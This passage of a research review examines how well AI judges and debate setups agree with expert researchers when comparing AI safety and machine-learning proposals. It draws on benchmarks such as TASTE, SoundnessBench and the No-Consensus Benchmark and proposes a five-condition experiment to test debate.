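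Inconsistency limits a judge's accuracy. If the verdict flips when the two proposals swap order, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so a judge that flips on 30% of pairs can be right at most 85% of the time. A consistent judge can still be wrong, since one that always picks the longer proposal gives the same verdict in both orders whether or not that proposal is better.

### Ten researchers and 92 pairs of proposals

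*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The two pairs held separate discussions, so the team could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

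The table shows how often the two pairs agreed on which proposal was better, according to how confident the first researcher was.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion and confidence filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Agreement was 49% with discussion alone and 59% with filtering alone. The 68% figure is based on only 65 comparisons. Discussion may have mainly helped people recognise which of their opinions were well founded.

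For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that other experts agree with these labels 77% of the time, but the scores behind that figure often come from two different people, each rating one of the proposals. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

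The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. The lowest score was about 41%, and every model except Fable 5 was within the range expected from guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because there were so few pairs. If 19 models guessed independently at random, the best would reach about 60% roughly four times in ten, so Fable 5's score taken alone is weak evidence of judgment. But its score rose when it reasoned for longer, from 48% to 60% for comparing proposals and from 46% to 58% for scoring them one at a time.

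Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A model can therefore do well on such tests without agreeing with experts about research proposals.

### Where the models went wrong

Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger shifts tended to score lower on accuracy, even though the team averaged the results from both orders.

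The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the research question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When the team hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those pairs. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the weakness matters for debate because opposing advocates usually defend rival answers to the same question.

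### What this implies for a debate's judge

*TASTE* tests single judges rather than debates, so each model read the proposals without hearing an advocate for either. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that the researchers had talked over their opinions while the models had not, and asked whether multi-agent debate was the main thing missing. One of the paper's authors granted that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after a discussion. The author also expected a model to gain more from longer private reasoning than from imitating the researchers' discussion, but the paper did not test this. Another reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

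A judge that guesses without a debate may still do well with one, as the experiments with hidden stories showed. But those judges could read quotations that settled the question, and no passage in a research proposal can show that the research will work.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic classified answers better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. If the same holds for proposals, a critic that scores near chance on TASTE would not help a judge that also scores near chance. A critic as good as Fable 5 would score about ten points higher than such a judge, and could help if the judge could tell which of its objections to believe.

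From transcripts of the researchers' discussions, Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to one person not knowing of earlier work. An advocate could resolve many of these disagreements, which make up about a third of the total, by pointing to a sentence or a paper. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work on new cases, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Opposing advocates could make these differences explicit, but the judge would have no quick way to check who was right.

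### Studies with better results for AI judges

Other comparisons with experts are less discouraging. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected over 6,000 expert votes on research proposals. Its 14 AI judges agreed with the experts on overall quality 59.5% to 72.6% of the time, with most judges in the low to middle 60s. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. Length had at most a moderate influence, since the judges picked the longer of two comparable proposals in 51% to 62% of clear verdicts.

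In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas from six systems. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59 on average, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The exception was soundness, on which both experts and models agreed least. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of finished research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other, though the true rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

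These tasks may be easier than TASTE because a finished report contains results, and because ideas from six systems may differ more in quality than proposals from a single system. Agreeing with experts as much as they agree with one another is also a modest achievement when the experts often disagree.

### Spotting unsound methods

Debate should work better for judging an idea's soundness than its overall quality, because a critic can name a specific flaw. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether single models notice such flaws before anyone runs the experiment. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and kept 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed about soundness, with 641 rated sound and 458 weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, but not its results. Twelve models, including Gemini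 2.5 Pro, then classified the plans.

With standard instructions, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. Stricter instructions told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong.

| Judge | Weak proposals rejected, standard | Sound proposals approved, standard | Weak proposals rejected, strict | Sound proposals approved, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |
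| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.0% | 99.4% | 39.3% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |

Strict instructions mostly changed how readily the models approved plans, not how well they told good plans from bad. The average of the two success rates was about 59% with standard instructions and 58% with strict ones; guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, improving from about 63% to 69%, while GPT-5.4 fell from about 70% to 50% because it rejected every plan.

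The average model was not much use as a filter. About 42% of all the proposals were weak, compared with about 37% of those it approved with standard instructions. The strict instructions lowered that share to about 28%, but the model also rejected nearly two-thirds of the sound proposals.

The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had read complete papers, so a disappointing result may have lowered their opinion of a method that looked reasonable in advance. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these experts called unsound. Stronger models have appeared since, so current error rates may be lower.

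An advocate assigned to oppose every plan would find fault with all 1,099. A judge that accepted every objection would behave like GPT-5.4 under the strict instructions, and one that accepted every confident defence would behave like Llama under the standard instructions. A debate would improve on both only if it helped the judge distinguish a fatal flaw from an ordinary limitation. Ho and colleagues did not test opposing advocates, but the dispute about the clinics suggests this may be possible, since a judge can check a claim about evening hours more easily than it can assess a whole plan.

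### Questions on which people lastingly disagree

Expert agreement is the wrong thing to look for on questions with two defensible answers. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built the No-Consensus Benchmark from about 900 such questions, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. It also covers moral dilemmas, political disputes, cultural norms and unsolved scientific problems. Where people's answers had been recorded, the researchers generally kept a question only if at most 70% had chosen the same side. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, they then measured how often five models stayed neutral on these questions.

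Each model answered the questions directly and could call them debatable. It also judged two prepared answers, one for each side, and could declare a tie. In the debates, two copies of the model argued opposite sides for three rounds and a third copy gave the verdict. The table shows how much less often, on average, the five models were neutral as judges than when they answered directly.

| Topic | Judge of two prepared answers | Judge of a debate |
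|---|---|---|
| Personal tastes | −83 points | −40 points |
| Unsolved problems | −88 | −56 |
| Controversial questions | −87 | −60 |
| Moral dilemmas | −52 | −42 |
| Who or what caused an event | −37 | −19 |
| Cultural and social norms | −64 | −24 |
| Ambiguous language | −27 | −5 |

Debate therefore made the models less neutral than a direct question did. The paper stresses this result, but its figures also show that models were more neutral when judging a debate than when judging two prepared answers in 33 of the 35 combinations of model and topic. Both exceptions involved Claude 3.5 Haiku. If a developer has already decided to have a model choose between opposing cases, using a debate instead of prepared answers may reduce the model's tendency to take sides.

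The fall in neutrality does not prove that the judges thought the questions were settled, because a judge can find one side better argued and still regard the question as open. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality is not always the right response, and the health service still has to decide how to spend its six weeks.

The outcome depended far more on the judge than on the debaters. Averaged over all topics, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates, GPT-4o in 33% to 40%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever of the five models argued. The choice of judge may therefore determine much of the verdict on a question of values before the debate begins. In a similar result from Carro and colleagues, one judge mostly favoured the same position on a moral dilemma, whoever defended it. All these models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with current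 ones.

### The missing experiment

No study found so far compares a pro and con debate with a single judge at choosing between ideas, then scores the choices by expert opinion or by carrying out the ideas. Ma and colleagues, for example, used discussion to write research proposals but had single models and two researchers judge them. The nearest evidence concerns summaries and dialogue. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, describes a system called DEBATE, in which one agent plays devil's advocate, that rated these texts better than earlier single-model evaluators did. Untested ideas, however, have no source for a critic to check them against, as summaries do.

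An experiment that would decide the matter could give the same judge the same pairs of proposals under five conditions:

1. The judge reads only the two proposals.
2. The judge reads only the proposals but may reason for as many tokens as a full debate uses.
3. The judge also reads one independent critique of each proposal.
4. The judge reads one speech for each proposal, written without sight of the other speech.
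5. The judge reads a full debate with replies.

The second condition would show whether any gain came only from more computation, and the last two would isolate the value of replies. The judge would see every pair in both orders.

The researchers would then carry out both proposals in every pair, whatever the verdict. If they carried out only the winners, they would never learn whether a rejected idea would have done better. They could follow the work of Chen and colleagues by using public benchmarks to measure how much a proposed training method reduces deception, and a benchmark held back until the end to check that the improvement is general. Chen and colleagues' comparison with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, also suggests a way to include a human baseline.

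Separately, a panel of experts would choose between the proposals before any results arrived. They should discuss their choices and state their confidence, since only that combination produced clear agreement in TASTE. They should not read the debates, because the advocates might persuade them along with the judge. If debate brought the judge's verdicts closer to the experts' choices but did not lead to better results, the debate would have taught the judge to predict expert taste.

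The experiment would need more pairs than TASTE has. Suppose debate changes 20% of the judge's verdicts from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 60% to 70%. Researchers would need about 230 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% threshold. They should also record how much better the chosen idea performed, because a wrong choice between two nearly equal ideas matters little.

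Such an experiment could not settle questions of value, because carrying out one side of a moral dilemma does not show that it was the right side. For these questions, researchers can test only whether the verdict stays the same when the judge, the order of the arguments or the advocate changes, and whether the judge recognises that reasonable people disagree.
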